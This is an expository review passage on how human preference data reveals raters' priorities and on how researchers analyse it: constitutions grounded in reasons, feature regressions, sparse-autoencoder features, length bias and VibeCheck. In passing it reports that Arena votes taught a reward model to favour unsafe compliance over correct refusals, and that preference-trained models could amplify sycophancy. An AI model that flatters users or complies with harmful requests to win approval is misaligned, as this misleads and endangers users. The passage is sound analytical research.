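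GCAI can't score general principles by how well they predict choices, so it ranks their clusters by how close together the candidates are. This closeness mostly measures how similarly people expressed themselves, though Bell and colleagues treat it as a rough sign of consensus. A cluster of three nearly identical requests for politeness would outrank a cluster of a hundred varied requests for honesty. Only the five top-ranked clusters enter a ten-principle constitution, so the ranking also discards most of the representation that the fair clustering had secured. A proportional guarantee for the final five would entitle any fifth of the candidates to a principle, which the ranking doesn't do.

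### Nine criteria for a constitution

Researchers usually evaluate a constitution by training a model on it or measuring how well it predicts choices. Bell and colleagues also wanted to assess the quality of the text itself, so they drew criteria from legal and political theory, guides to writing national constitutions, and earlier work on AI. They took generality, clarity and coherence from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and fairness and consensus from John Rawls's idea that a constitution should be acceptable to everyone it governs.

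| Criterion | Question | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Moral grounding | Does ethical rigour inform it? | Both |
| Fairness | Does it treat everyone affected equally? | Single principles |
| Consensus | Could people with different values reasonably accept it? | Whole constitutions |
| Generality | Does it apply in many contexts? | Single principles |
| Clarity | Is its meaning unambiguous? | Single principles |
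| Coherence | Can its principles coexist without contradiction? | Whole constitutions |
| Feasibility | Can an AI act on it? | Single principles |
| Constancy | Will it stay relevant over time? | Single principles |
| Faithfulness | Does it resist being twisted against its intent? | Single principles |

None of the nine criteria concerns whether a constitution captures the reasons behind people's choices, so a constitution could meet all of them and still misrepresent the people whose data produced it.

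### Comparing whole lists and single principles

As a baseline, Bell and colleagues ran the original algorithm on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons, without the reasons, to produce another ten principles. These baseline principles are mostly about presentation, and several nearly repeat each other, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Provide detailed informative content about the topic". The grounded list, by contrast, includes principles about accuracy, avoiding false or harmful information, impartiality, and kindness.

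The researchers showed both lists to 51 US adults, who chose between them on five questions.

| Question | Grounded | Baseline | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which do you prefer for governing AI in the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could more people accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

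People clearly preferred the grounded constitution, though the results for coherence and consensus are weaker. The paper's 71% win rate for consensus excludes ties. With ties included, just under half of people thought the grounded constitution would be more widely acceptable. Its principles can also conflict. One puts natural expression above "rigid structural constraints", while another calls for step-by-step instructions.

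When participants explained their preferences, they mentioned factuality most often, in 19 of 51 answers about personal preference and 18 of 51 about governing AI. Bell and colleagues also report that all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded list. That number conflicts with their table of themes, which counts these themes only 48 times in total. In half of the 20 answers that favoured the baseline, participants expected it to produce more direct responses.

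Another 50 people each rated six principles, three from each list, without being told about the lists. They scored each principle from 1 to 5 on seven of the criteria, and on whether they agreed with it personally and as a principle for governing AI. The grounded list no longer had an advantage in these ratings.

| Rating | Baseline | Grounded | Difference, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agreement | 4.57 | 4.44 | −0.13 ± 0.17 |
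| Suitable for governing AI | 4.44 | 4.39 | −0.05 ± 0.17 |
| Moral grounding | 3.96 | 3.90 | −0.06 ± 0.19 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.08 | −0.25 ± 0.18 |
| Generality | 4.40 | 4.34 | −0.06 ± 0.18 |
| Clarity | 4.18 | 4.02 | −0.16 ± 0.22 |
| Feasibility | 4.31 | 4.23 | −0.07 ± 0.17 |
| Constancy | 4.40 | 4.27 | −0.13 ± 0.16 |
| Faithfulness | 4.15 | 3.97 | −0.18 ± 0.17 |

All nine differences favour the baseline. The text of the paper counts one criterion as statistically significant, but the intervals for both fairness and faithfulness exclude zero. The faithfulness result only just does so, and with nine comparisons it could easily be chance. (An appendix table assigns six of the 20 principles to the wrong list. The averages above match the corrected assignments, so the error doesn't seem to affect them.)

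Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. This is plausible, and a simple version of it would explain the results. Nearly everyone agrees with any well-meant principle on its own, as the averages above 4 suggest, so single ratings hardly distinguish between principles. When people compare two lists, they can notice what one of them lacks. A list with several principles about detail and none about truth can get high ratings for each principle and still look like a poor way to govern an AI. Consistent with this, the principle about factual accuracy came only tenth out of 20 in the single ratings, although factuality was the most common theme when people explained their choice between lists.

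The researchers also trained a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (62.4% for the grounded version and 62.1% for the baseline) and on a test of social bias. The researchers labelled 37% of the baseline model's answers in response to 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful content as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the grounded model's.

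Some of those labels are questionable. When asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the baseline model described a rumour about a waterproof phone and repeatedly said it was false. The researchers labelled this answer as both misinformation and a harmful or violent suggestion. Still, the 26-point gap probably reflects a real difference, which is unsurprising because only the grounded constitution includes an instruction to avoid harmful information.

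### Whether the reasons made the difference

Survey participants preferred the grounded list to the baseline list, but this doesn't show that raters' reasons made it better, because half of its principles came from PRISM's general statements, which the baseline was made without. Bell and colleagues don't mark which five these were, but the principles on fairness and safety probably came from PRISM, since HelpSteer2's reasons rarely mention either subject. If so, many participants who preferred the grounded list may have been responding to the general statements.

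The principles also differed in wording. GCAI used GPT-4.1 to summarise several candidates into each final principle, whereas the baseline used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to generate its short rules. Some participants may have preferred GCAI's fuller phrasing.

Researchers could isolate the effect of reasons by running GCAI twice on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons, once with the raters' reasons and once without. Both runs would have to leave out PRISM and use the same models, clustering and summarising. Researchers could also add five PRISM principles to the baseline's best five. If people liked this mixed list about as much as the grounded one, the general statements would explain most of the survey result. Neither comparison would show whether the principles match what raters had in mind. To test that, researchers could set some reasons aside and ask the people who wrote them which version's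 principles come closer.

Wang and colleagues tested whether written reasons help a model predict choices. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model to write out a rater's reason before naming the better response, and another to name only the better response. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, the version trained with reasons scored 88.1 and the other scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model infers why a response is better more effectively than it learns this from people's explanations, but they caution that their dataset was small and the reasons unstructured. The result concerns prediction, so it doesn't contradict the claim that reasons help to explain choices, but it does suggest that a constitution built from reasons won't necessarily reconstruct choices better. Bell and colleagues evaluated their constitutions with surveys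 and trained models, not by reconstruction accuracy.

### Reasons as rationalisations

The reason a person writes for a choice can also be wrong. As the PRISM data suggested, people can accurately describe their impression of a response without knowing what in the text caused it. They can even explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the next page showed the rejected response under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases.

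One participant had chosen an answer that linked "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited details found only in that answer. Some other justifications described the response the person had originally chosen. But participants who missed a swap wrote justifications that Wu could not distinguish from genuine ones by their length or timing.

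HelpSteer2's reasons are probably more reliable than those in Wu's study. Wu's participants saw only one response while they wrote, and many of the pairs must have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. HelpSteer2's raters had scored both responses on five attributes before comparing them. But someone who has just scored correctness and received an official list of priorities is likely to explain their choice in those terms, so some principles inferred from such reasons may just restate the guidelines.

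Rationalisations can also hide motives that people would rather not admit. *A Model of Justification* (2020) describes an experiment in which people favoured a male job candidate both when he had the better education and when he had more experience. They denied that gender mattered and cited whichever advantage he had. If raters justified their choices like this, GCAI's scoring could show that their stated reasons were incomplete, because "choose the more experienced candidate" would predict the wrong choice whenever the man had less experience. But GCAI would never propose a principle about gender, since nobody wrote one down. An algorithm that guesses principles from the choices might propose one, so each approach can find motives that the other misses.

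Collecting explanations more carefully may help somewhat. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about privacy, annotators mark whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant, then choose a response and explain why. They see an AI-written comparison only afterwards, so it can't influence their first explanation. A language model also checks the explanations against the annotators' other answers. This check can detect careless or inconsistent reasons, but a consistent explanation can still be a rationalisation.

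### From candidate to constitution

Bell and colleagues describe GCAI's output as a candidate that people should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on it, but the method has no procedure for ratification. They write that its scores don't count as public support, because the people behind the data have never seen the principles being scored. They also combined reasons from one group with general statements from another, and would prefer to collect both from the people the AI will serve.

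Public voting on principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI, could fill the gap, and it requires candidate principles. The surveys suggest that people should vote on complete lists as well as single principles, since they can like every principle in a list and still find the list inadequate. *Living constitutions* proposes keeping commitments to human rights and democratic values relatively fixed and leaving operational rules open to repeated public revision. For GCAI, that would make a principle about step-by-step instructions much easier to change than one about impartiality.

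## Measuring which response features predict choices

Raters can only write down reasons they are aware of and willing to admit, but a researcher can model their choices statistically without those reasons. The researcher scores both responses in each pair on a set of features, then fits a regression that predicts the choice from the differences in scores. Unlike a plain list of principles, the regression gives each feature a weight, which indicates how much it counts relative to the others.

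Most researchers use logistic regression. With features numbered by $k$, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{Ak} - x_{Bk})$$

Here $x_{Ak}$ is A's score on feature $k$, $\beta_k$ is the feature's revealed weight, and $\alpha$ accounts for a general tendency to pick whichever response appears as A. This is the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, with each response's overall score replaced by a weighted sum of its feature scores.

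The bread question can serve as an example again, with invented weights of 0.8 for "tells the user what to do next" and 0.3 per standard deviation of length, and with $\alpha$ set to zero. Response A gives a next step and B doesn't, but A is one standard deviation shorter. Then $z = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.5$, and the model predicts that 62% of raters would choose A. If the two were equally long, the figure would be 69%. If A were shorter and neither response gave a next step, it would be 43%.

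Each weight describes the association between one feature and people's choices, holding the other features in the regression constant. A feature the researcher left out, such as friendliness, can still distort that weight, so the results depend heavily on where the features come from.

### Features chosen in advance

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) published an early study of this kind, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They took about 5,200 single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena, left out ties, and sorted the rest into ten kinds of request, such as advice, coding and creative writing, plus a group of unsafe requests. They then defined 29 properties of responses. Twenty-one are basic, including friendliness, formatting, length and admission of limits. Five apply only to some requests, such as support for an opinion the user has expressed. The last three count minor, moderate and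 severe errors.

GPT-4-Turbo rated the responses on nearly all the properties, and a program counted the words. For each property, Li and colleagues recorded only whether response A was better than, worse than or equal to response B (+1, −1 or 0), so a slightly friendlier response counted the same as a much friendlier one. They fitted a separate regression for each kind of request, using a Bayesian method that assumes weights are close to zero unless the data support larger ones. They report each weight as the probability that people choose a response that is better on that property and equal on all the others.

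They ran the same analysis on the preferences of 32 language models. These are the average results for errors.

| The response has fewer... | People choose it | GPT-4-Turbo chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors, but the table compares people with GPT-4-Turbo, which also labeled the errors. GPT-4-Turbo can penalize a response for any error it can detect, whereas an Arena visitor who asked about an unfamiliar subject may not have noticed the error. The labels are mostly sound, since four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the detected errors. But the table can't show whether people cared less about the errors or just missed more of them.

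In the 388 conversations where the user had expressed an opinion, support for that opinion had the largest weight of the 29 properties. When a request contained a mistake or a bias, people paid little attention to whether the response corrected it. Admitting limits was among the three least favoured properties in all nine groups of requests in the main results. This fits the PRISM data, where refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers were also associated with lower ratings, though the survey never asked about them. People may be reacting to the lack of an answer rather than to the honesty, because a response that admits its limits often doesn't contain an answer.

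Li and colleagues also tested some of the weights by changing the responses. They instructed four models to display either the three properties a judge liked most or the three it liked least. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, the favoured properties raised one model's win rate from 50% to 82%. When two of the researchers judged responses to 80 prompts, the favoured properties raised win rates by at most 3.75 points, or three prompts, while the disliked properties lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. So it seems easier to make people reject a response with these properties than to make them prefer it, though the evidence is weak because there were only two human judges and both knew the project.

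The same kind of regression can serve as a reward model. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used a language model to score responses on 13 fixed features, such as specificity, readability and bias. They added length as another feature and fitted the weights to human choices. The model has only 14 weights to learn, and two versions trained on separate halves of the data stayed much closer to each other than two ordinary reward models did. When each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, Claude 2 preferred the compositional model's pick to a random response 74% of the time, or 81% when GPT-3.5 scored the features. The figure for an ordinary reward model of the same size as the 74% version was 59%. No people judged these responses. One of the 13 features is "helpfulness", and scoring it comes close to judging which response is better.

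With a fixed list of properties, researchers can only find the ones they thought to include. Li and colleagues say that writing the properties and their prompts is laborious, and suggest that future work discover properties automatically. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that automatically generated features predicted preferences about as well as Go and colleagues' hand-written ones when the two sets were the same size, and better when there were more generated features.

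### Learning features from the responses

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough work on learned features. It first distinguishes a dataset's "measurable preferences", the ways in which its paired responses differ, from its "expressed preferences", the differences that predict which response people chose. A list of weights doesn't separate the two. Bell and colleagues made a similar point about contextual principles, which can't cover a property that never differs between the responses shown. By examining measurable preferences, researchers can check for such gaps before they pay anyone to compare responses.

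To find the measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues subtract response B's embedding from response A's, much as Henneking and Beger did with chosen and rejected responses. The result is a long list of numbers representing how the two responses differ. Individual numbers can't be read as features, because a property such as friendliness affects many of them at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites such a list in a more readable form. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate step. In this case, the first half of the network converts the list of differences into 32 feature values, and the second half tries to rebuild the list from them. Each feature has a fixed pattern, $d_j$, and the rebuilt list is roughly the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its feature's value for that pair, $z_j$:

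$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\,d_j$$

"Sparse" means that only a few of the values can differ from zero, on average four per pair. Because the network can use so few patterns for each pair, it does best by learning ones that recur across many pairs, such as one response using emojis when the other doesn't. Without this restriction, it could describe every difference as a mixture of all 32 patterns, and the individual patterns need not be interpretable. The sign of $z_j$ indicates which response has more of the feature. The network never receives the raters' choices.

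To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for that feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and picks the response in each that better fits the description. Movva and colleagues keep a description only if these picks correlate with the feature's values more strongly than chance would explain.

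Finally, they regress the choices on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count, and report how much having the feature changes a response's predicted win rate. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much people value a correct answer.

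### Findings across seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Others were HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a collection of Reddit comments with their votes. Another, Community Alignment, gave its raters the same instruction as PRISM to hold conversations about values, but the responses differ in other ways. PRISM drew on 21 models, and its pairs often differ in whether the model engages with a question about abortion or religion at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the pairs differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice. (VibeCheck, by contrast, looks for axes that separate two particular models.)

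Two preferences appeared in all the datasets. People favoured direct, relevant answers, and they preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset. The last column in this selection shows how often each feature occurs.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
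| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8% | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps, not advice about mindset | +17% | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
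| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement, not guidance | +10% | 18% |

Some of these preferences conflict across datasets. Reddit users preferred encouragement to practical guidance, while Community Alignment raters preferred actionable steps. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and the Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Training one model on a mixture of these datasets may teach it contradictory preferences, and a short list of principles inferred from the mixture would hide the conflict.

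The PRISM results also help explain why, in the bias audit that used inferred principles, a rule favouring neutrality fitted PRISM but failed on the Arena. PRISM participants disliked both answers that took a firm position and answers that declined to take any. They seem to have wanted balanced discussion of controversial subjects, which the rule "choose the more neutral response" only partly captures.

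A feature's name can be misleading, as the result for sustainability shows. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the responses had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant to the request. Community Alignment raters may still care about the environment, since 75% of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise the subject even when someone asks about it.

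### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues use AUC, the ranking measure from *Chain of Alignment*, to measure how well the features predict choices. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The 32 features averaged 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned from a three-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.766. The researchers report that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The two averages give 65%, so the paper presumably averages the share for each dataset. The features also achieved 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing.

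This is a good result for about four active features per pair, but 0.672 is closer to chance than to perfect prediction, and it doesn't mean that the features explain two-thirds of people's choices. The reward model is itself far from perfect.

There is also some evidence that the features correspond to raters' reasons for their choices. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices, and the method didn't use those explanations. A judge model found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features. Many explanations must be quite general, since a third matched inactive features, but the gap is large. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 of the predictive features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

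Using readable features seems to make predictions somewhat less accurate. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used the same technique to predict the choices of three judge models. It produced 18 features with reliable descriptions and predicted the choices with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.66. Features taken from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had reliable descriptions. If the same is true of people's choices, the properties that are easiest to name will account for only part of what a model can learn from preference data.

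### Votes against refusals

Refusal had the largest effect of any feature on the Arena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with high values for this feature and found that one model had usually refused a toxic request, correctly, while the other had often produced unsafe content. People overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe response. Three of the five strongest features on the Arena raised similar concerns. Inverse Constitutional AI, run for comparison, missed these preferences.

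This probably reflects who votes more than what the public wants. On the Arena, the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, so the people judging a refusal to write sexual content are those who requested the content. In HH-RLHF, paid raters preferred responses that declined violent or illegal requests. Judge models may not reproduce the Arena's preference either. Wedgwood and colleagues combined pairs from the Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment and found that the effect of fulfilling harmful requests on win rates was about six points less favourable when GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses than when people did.

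Because each feature has a value for every pair, a developer can find the pairs responsible for an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 Arena pairs with the highest values for refusal, then trained a reward model on the altered data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random choice would score 25%, this model scored 46.2%. A model trained on the original choices scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. Scores on other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error.

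That is a large improvement for so few changes, although the model still failed more than half of the safety questions. The same edit also reordered the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50. The method identified which votes to examine, but it was the researchers who decided those votes were wrong. Developers could use the same technique to overrule any preference they disliked, so it matters that they publish which ones they changed.

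### Which preferences to personalise

The Community Alignment dataset records which rater made each choice, and many raters judged enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate how much a feature's weight varies from person to person. They assume that people's weights follow a bell curve around the average, and they estimate its standard deviation. The standard deviation for paragraphs versus bulleted lists was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. Most people preferred lists, but they estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

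The researchers then fitted personal weights for formatting alone, starting from the average weights and adjusting them with up to 16 of a person's conversations. This improved prediction on that person's other conversations by up to 1.1%, a small gain like those Chen and colleagues found in PRISM, but from a single feature. With only a few conversations per person, choosing the ones whose answers differed most in formatting helped more than choosing at random.

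Movva and colleagues see an advantage in choosing what to personalise. A company could adapt the layout of responses to each person's taste without also adapting their political content. Methods that adapt an opaque reward model may predict choices better, but they don't allow this control.

### Twenty-one categories of preference

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) uses a language model to propose reasons for each choice. The study kept 18,319 English, single-turn Arena conversations with a clear winner. GPT-4o read each pair of responses along with the user's choice and listed preferences that could explain it. GPT-4o then sorted the 4,469 distinct preferences into 230 groups, and the researchers kept the 21 groups that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%),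 accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%). Most conversations had two of these 21 preferences.

These 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 proposed preferences. The paper's abstract says they capture that share of preference variation across individuals, but Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't compare individuals to obtain the number, and they didn't use the categories to predict choices. The list would also predict choices badly without more information, because it includes both thoroughness and conciseness and so could explain a win by either the longer or the shorter answer.

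In a human check, 50 raters each saw 20 pairs, learned which response had won, and ticked possible explanations. They ticked the one GPT-4o had generated for that pair over 70% of the time and "other reason" 8.35% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues infer that the categories cover more than 90% of human preferences. But the check shows only that the explanations sound right to people, because these raters were explaining someone else's choice and had little reason to tick "other" when they saw a plausible explanation.

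The evidence that the labels correspond to something in the text is better. Training a model on the choices labelled "concise" made its answers 60% shorter. The categories also varied sensibly by subject, with humour and originality more common in the arts than in computer science. The study is therefore more useful for describing preferences than for measuring how few there are.

### How predictable choices are

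Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research, has looked for a limit on how well anyone can predict choices from the text. In its HUMAINE project, people in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models about a subject they choose, compare them on four aspects such as communication style and trust, and pick an overall winner. *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, collected through June 2026. Prolific has a commercial interest in the conclusion that software can't replace human raters, and it doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

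The predictors used length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and quality scores from a language model. They predicted the rater's choice about 66% of the time and were about as accurate when Prolific tested them on new raters. Embeddings alone reached about 59%. A judge model that read both conversations side by side changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when its prompt included the rater's earlier reasoning. Most errors came from comparisons where the models were close, since prediction was easy when one was clearly better.

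One of these attempts bears directly on the categories of Vodrahalli and colleagues. Prolific had a language model explain choices it could see, turned the explanations into features such as "cites named sources", and then scored the conversations on those features without revealing the choices. Adding them made prediction 1.4 points worse. Explanations that had seemed convincing were no use once the model couldn't see the answer. Findeis and colleagues had a similar experience with untested principles, though theirs became useful after filtering. (In a recent variation, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, fit a statistical model to a language model's comparisons, but they tested it on cover letters and Reddit debates instead of chatbot responses.)

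Prolific's second argument for the limit comes from a factor analysis of its five rating questions, in which one overall impression accounts for 65% of the variation. The company thinks the match with the 66% of predictions that were correct is probably no coincidence. It could easily be one, because a share of variation and a share of correct predictions are different quantities. Guessing explains none of the variation but still gets half of the predictions right.

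The pooled model that Chen and colleagues fitted to PRISM ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, so results in the mid-sixties aren't peculiar to Prolific, but they may still reflect the methods more than the people. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report that ten text-only reward models stayed below an AUC of 0.74 on HH-RLHF, and that the best one reached 0.84 once it also received length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. This gain is surprisingly large for features they describe as individually weak, so it needs replication. Prolific doesn't claim that the remaining 34% in its own results is noise, and it plans to test this by asking the same people to judge the same comparisons twice.

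Knowing who the rater was didn't help Prolific predict the winner, but a rater's history did help predict whether they would name a winner or call a tie. The AUC for predicting ties rose from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70.

The company also estimated how individual properties of a response relate to winning. An odds ratio above 1 means the response with more of the property wins more often. The second column adjusts for the overall strength of the two models.

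| Property, as a language model scored it | All votes | Adjusted for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

After the adjustment, if two responses are otherwise evenly matched, one that scores a standard deviation higher on achieving the user's goal has a 56% chance of winning. The same lead in sycophancy gives 53%. People therefore favored sycophancy, though less than achieving the goal, and a reward model trained on their choices could amplify it. Prolific says the unadjusted figure for sycophancy is inflated because weak models happen to be sycophantic. That would seem to lower the figure instead, since weak models lose more often.

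### Length and information

The result for verbosity is unexpected, because most other evidence suggests that people prefer longer responses. In PRISM, length had the largest weight of the twelve features, and the bias audit found a similar tendency on the Arena. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and AI judgements in several languages, reports a slight human bias towards longer responses. The bias grew with the difference in length between responses, then weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words.

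Part of the disagreement may be about what "length" means. Prolific's verbosity scores come from a language model, which may have marked down padding without penalising long answers that needed their length. Some of Prolific's participants complained about a "wall of text" but chose the response anyway because its content was better. In Prolific's summary, people reward information rather than word count.

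Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They propose that a response's perceived quality has two parts:

$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the response is given the prompt. Longer responses usually have more information mass.

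One study varied GPT-4's answers and compared them with its ordinary ones. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and ordinary ones more often than concise ones. Detailed answers are both longer and more informative, so this result doesn't show which difference mattered. Repeating the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with loosely related details also lost. Extra words therefore didn't help by themselves, but repetition is such an obvious fault that the repetition test can't rule out a milder preference for length.

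These experiments used GPT-4 as the judge, so they are weak evidence about people. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose the long answer and people chose the short one. People can also mistake length for information. PRISM participants tended to perceive longer answers as more factual, and *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a comparison site run by the French government, warns that some visitors may vote without reading both responses carefully. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the measures most relevant to safety.

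Researchers can control for length by limiting it when they collect the data, as PRISM did, or by including it in the regression, as Movva and colleagues do. Without that control, features that mostly reflect length appear among the expressed preferences. Leaderboards can use a length-controlled win rate, which removes the part of the result that a regression attributes to length. Hu and colleagues instead built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each response with a reference answer of similar length. On AdapAlpaca, models still improved after training with DPO, but by less than on the ordinary benchmark, so some of the apparent gain had come with longer answers.

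All of these controls can remove too much. Suppose raters care only about how many useful facts an answer contains, and each fact takes about 20 words. A regression that includes only length will give it a large weight, even though raters don't care about length itself. If a researcher subtracts the effect of length, they also subtract most of the value of the facts, and a thorough model will look little better than a terse one. Including the number of useful facts in the regression would solve this, because length would then get no weight. But researchers rarely have a good measure of useful information, so it is best to read estimates with and without the length control together.

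## Stylistic axes for a particular task, compared with principles

The features in the previous section describe whole datasets. Someone choosing between two models for one job, such as answering customers' questions, needs to know how the models differ on that kind of request and whether the difference matters to the people who will read the answers. Dunlap and colleagues built VibeCheck for this purpose. People who use several models can often tell which one wrote an answer by traits that tests of correctness don't measure. For example, users found Llama 3 friendly and GPT-4 and Claude more formal, which might make Llama the better choice for customer service and Claude for code.

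### How VibeCheck finds axes

VibeCheck starts from prompts that two models have both answered. GPT-4o receives 20 of these prompts with both answers, usually in batches of five, but isn't told which answer people preferred. For each batch, it proposes five to ten axes on which the answers differ and describes the two ends of each axis. Further steps merge similar axes until about ten remain.

Two cheaper judge models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then compare each pair of answers on each axis. The score is 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are similar or the axis doesn't apply, as when an axis concerns coding style and neither answer contains code. Judge models often favour an answer because of its position, so VibeCheck gives each judge every pair in both orders and sets the judge's score to 0 if the result changes with the order. It then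 averages the two judges' scores, rounding 0.5 to 1 and −0.5 to −1. If one judge gives 0, the other's score therefore stands, while opposite scores average to 0.

Having two judges compare 839 pairs in both orders on ten axes takes 33,560 verdicts, which is why Dunlap and colleagues used inexpensive models as judges. They concede that these judges are often wrong, and give examples from mathematics and from questions whose answers change over time.

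Next, VibeCheck fits a classifier that uses the axis scores to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o reads pairs that the classifier got wrong and proposes axes missing from the current list. Most of the experiments repeated this for three rounds. Because the new axes are based on errors in identifying the models, each round looks for differences that better distinguish the two models, whether or not users care about those differences.

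### Three tests for an axis

Dunlap and colleagues want an axis to be well defined, to differentiate the models and to matter to users.

An axis is well defined if different judges agree on it. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the judges' agreement for the amount one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{agree}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two judges give the same score on 60% of pairs and chance would produce 40%, kappa is 0.33. VibeCheck discards axes with a kappa below 0.2, so at the same chance level it would keep an axis if the judges agreed on 52% of pairs. This is a low threshold, and it only measures agreement between two language models, which may share a misreading that people wouldn't make.

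An axis differentiates the models if one model's answers are consistently higher on it. Its separability is the average score over all the prompts $p$ in the dataset $D$:

$$\text{sep}(\nu) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p,\ o_A,\ o_B)$$

Here $\nu$ is the axis, and $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the two models' answers. Suppose the models answer ten prompts and the scores for friendliness are 1, 1, 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0, −1 and 1. They add up to 4, so the separability is 0.4. The table adds two more invented axes for the same ten prompts.

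| Axis | A higher | No difference, or doesn't apply | A lower | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Comments in code | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Level of detail | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

VibeCheck discards axes with a separability below 0.05 (presumably in absolute value, since it keeps some axes on which the first model is lower). If model A's answers were friendlier with a separability of 0.4, someone who always attributed the friendlier answer to A, and tossed a coin when there was no difference, would be right on seven prompts out of ten on average. In general, this accuracy is 50% plus half the separability, so an axis can be kept when guessing this way is only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than tossing a coin every time.

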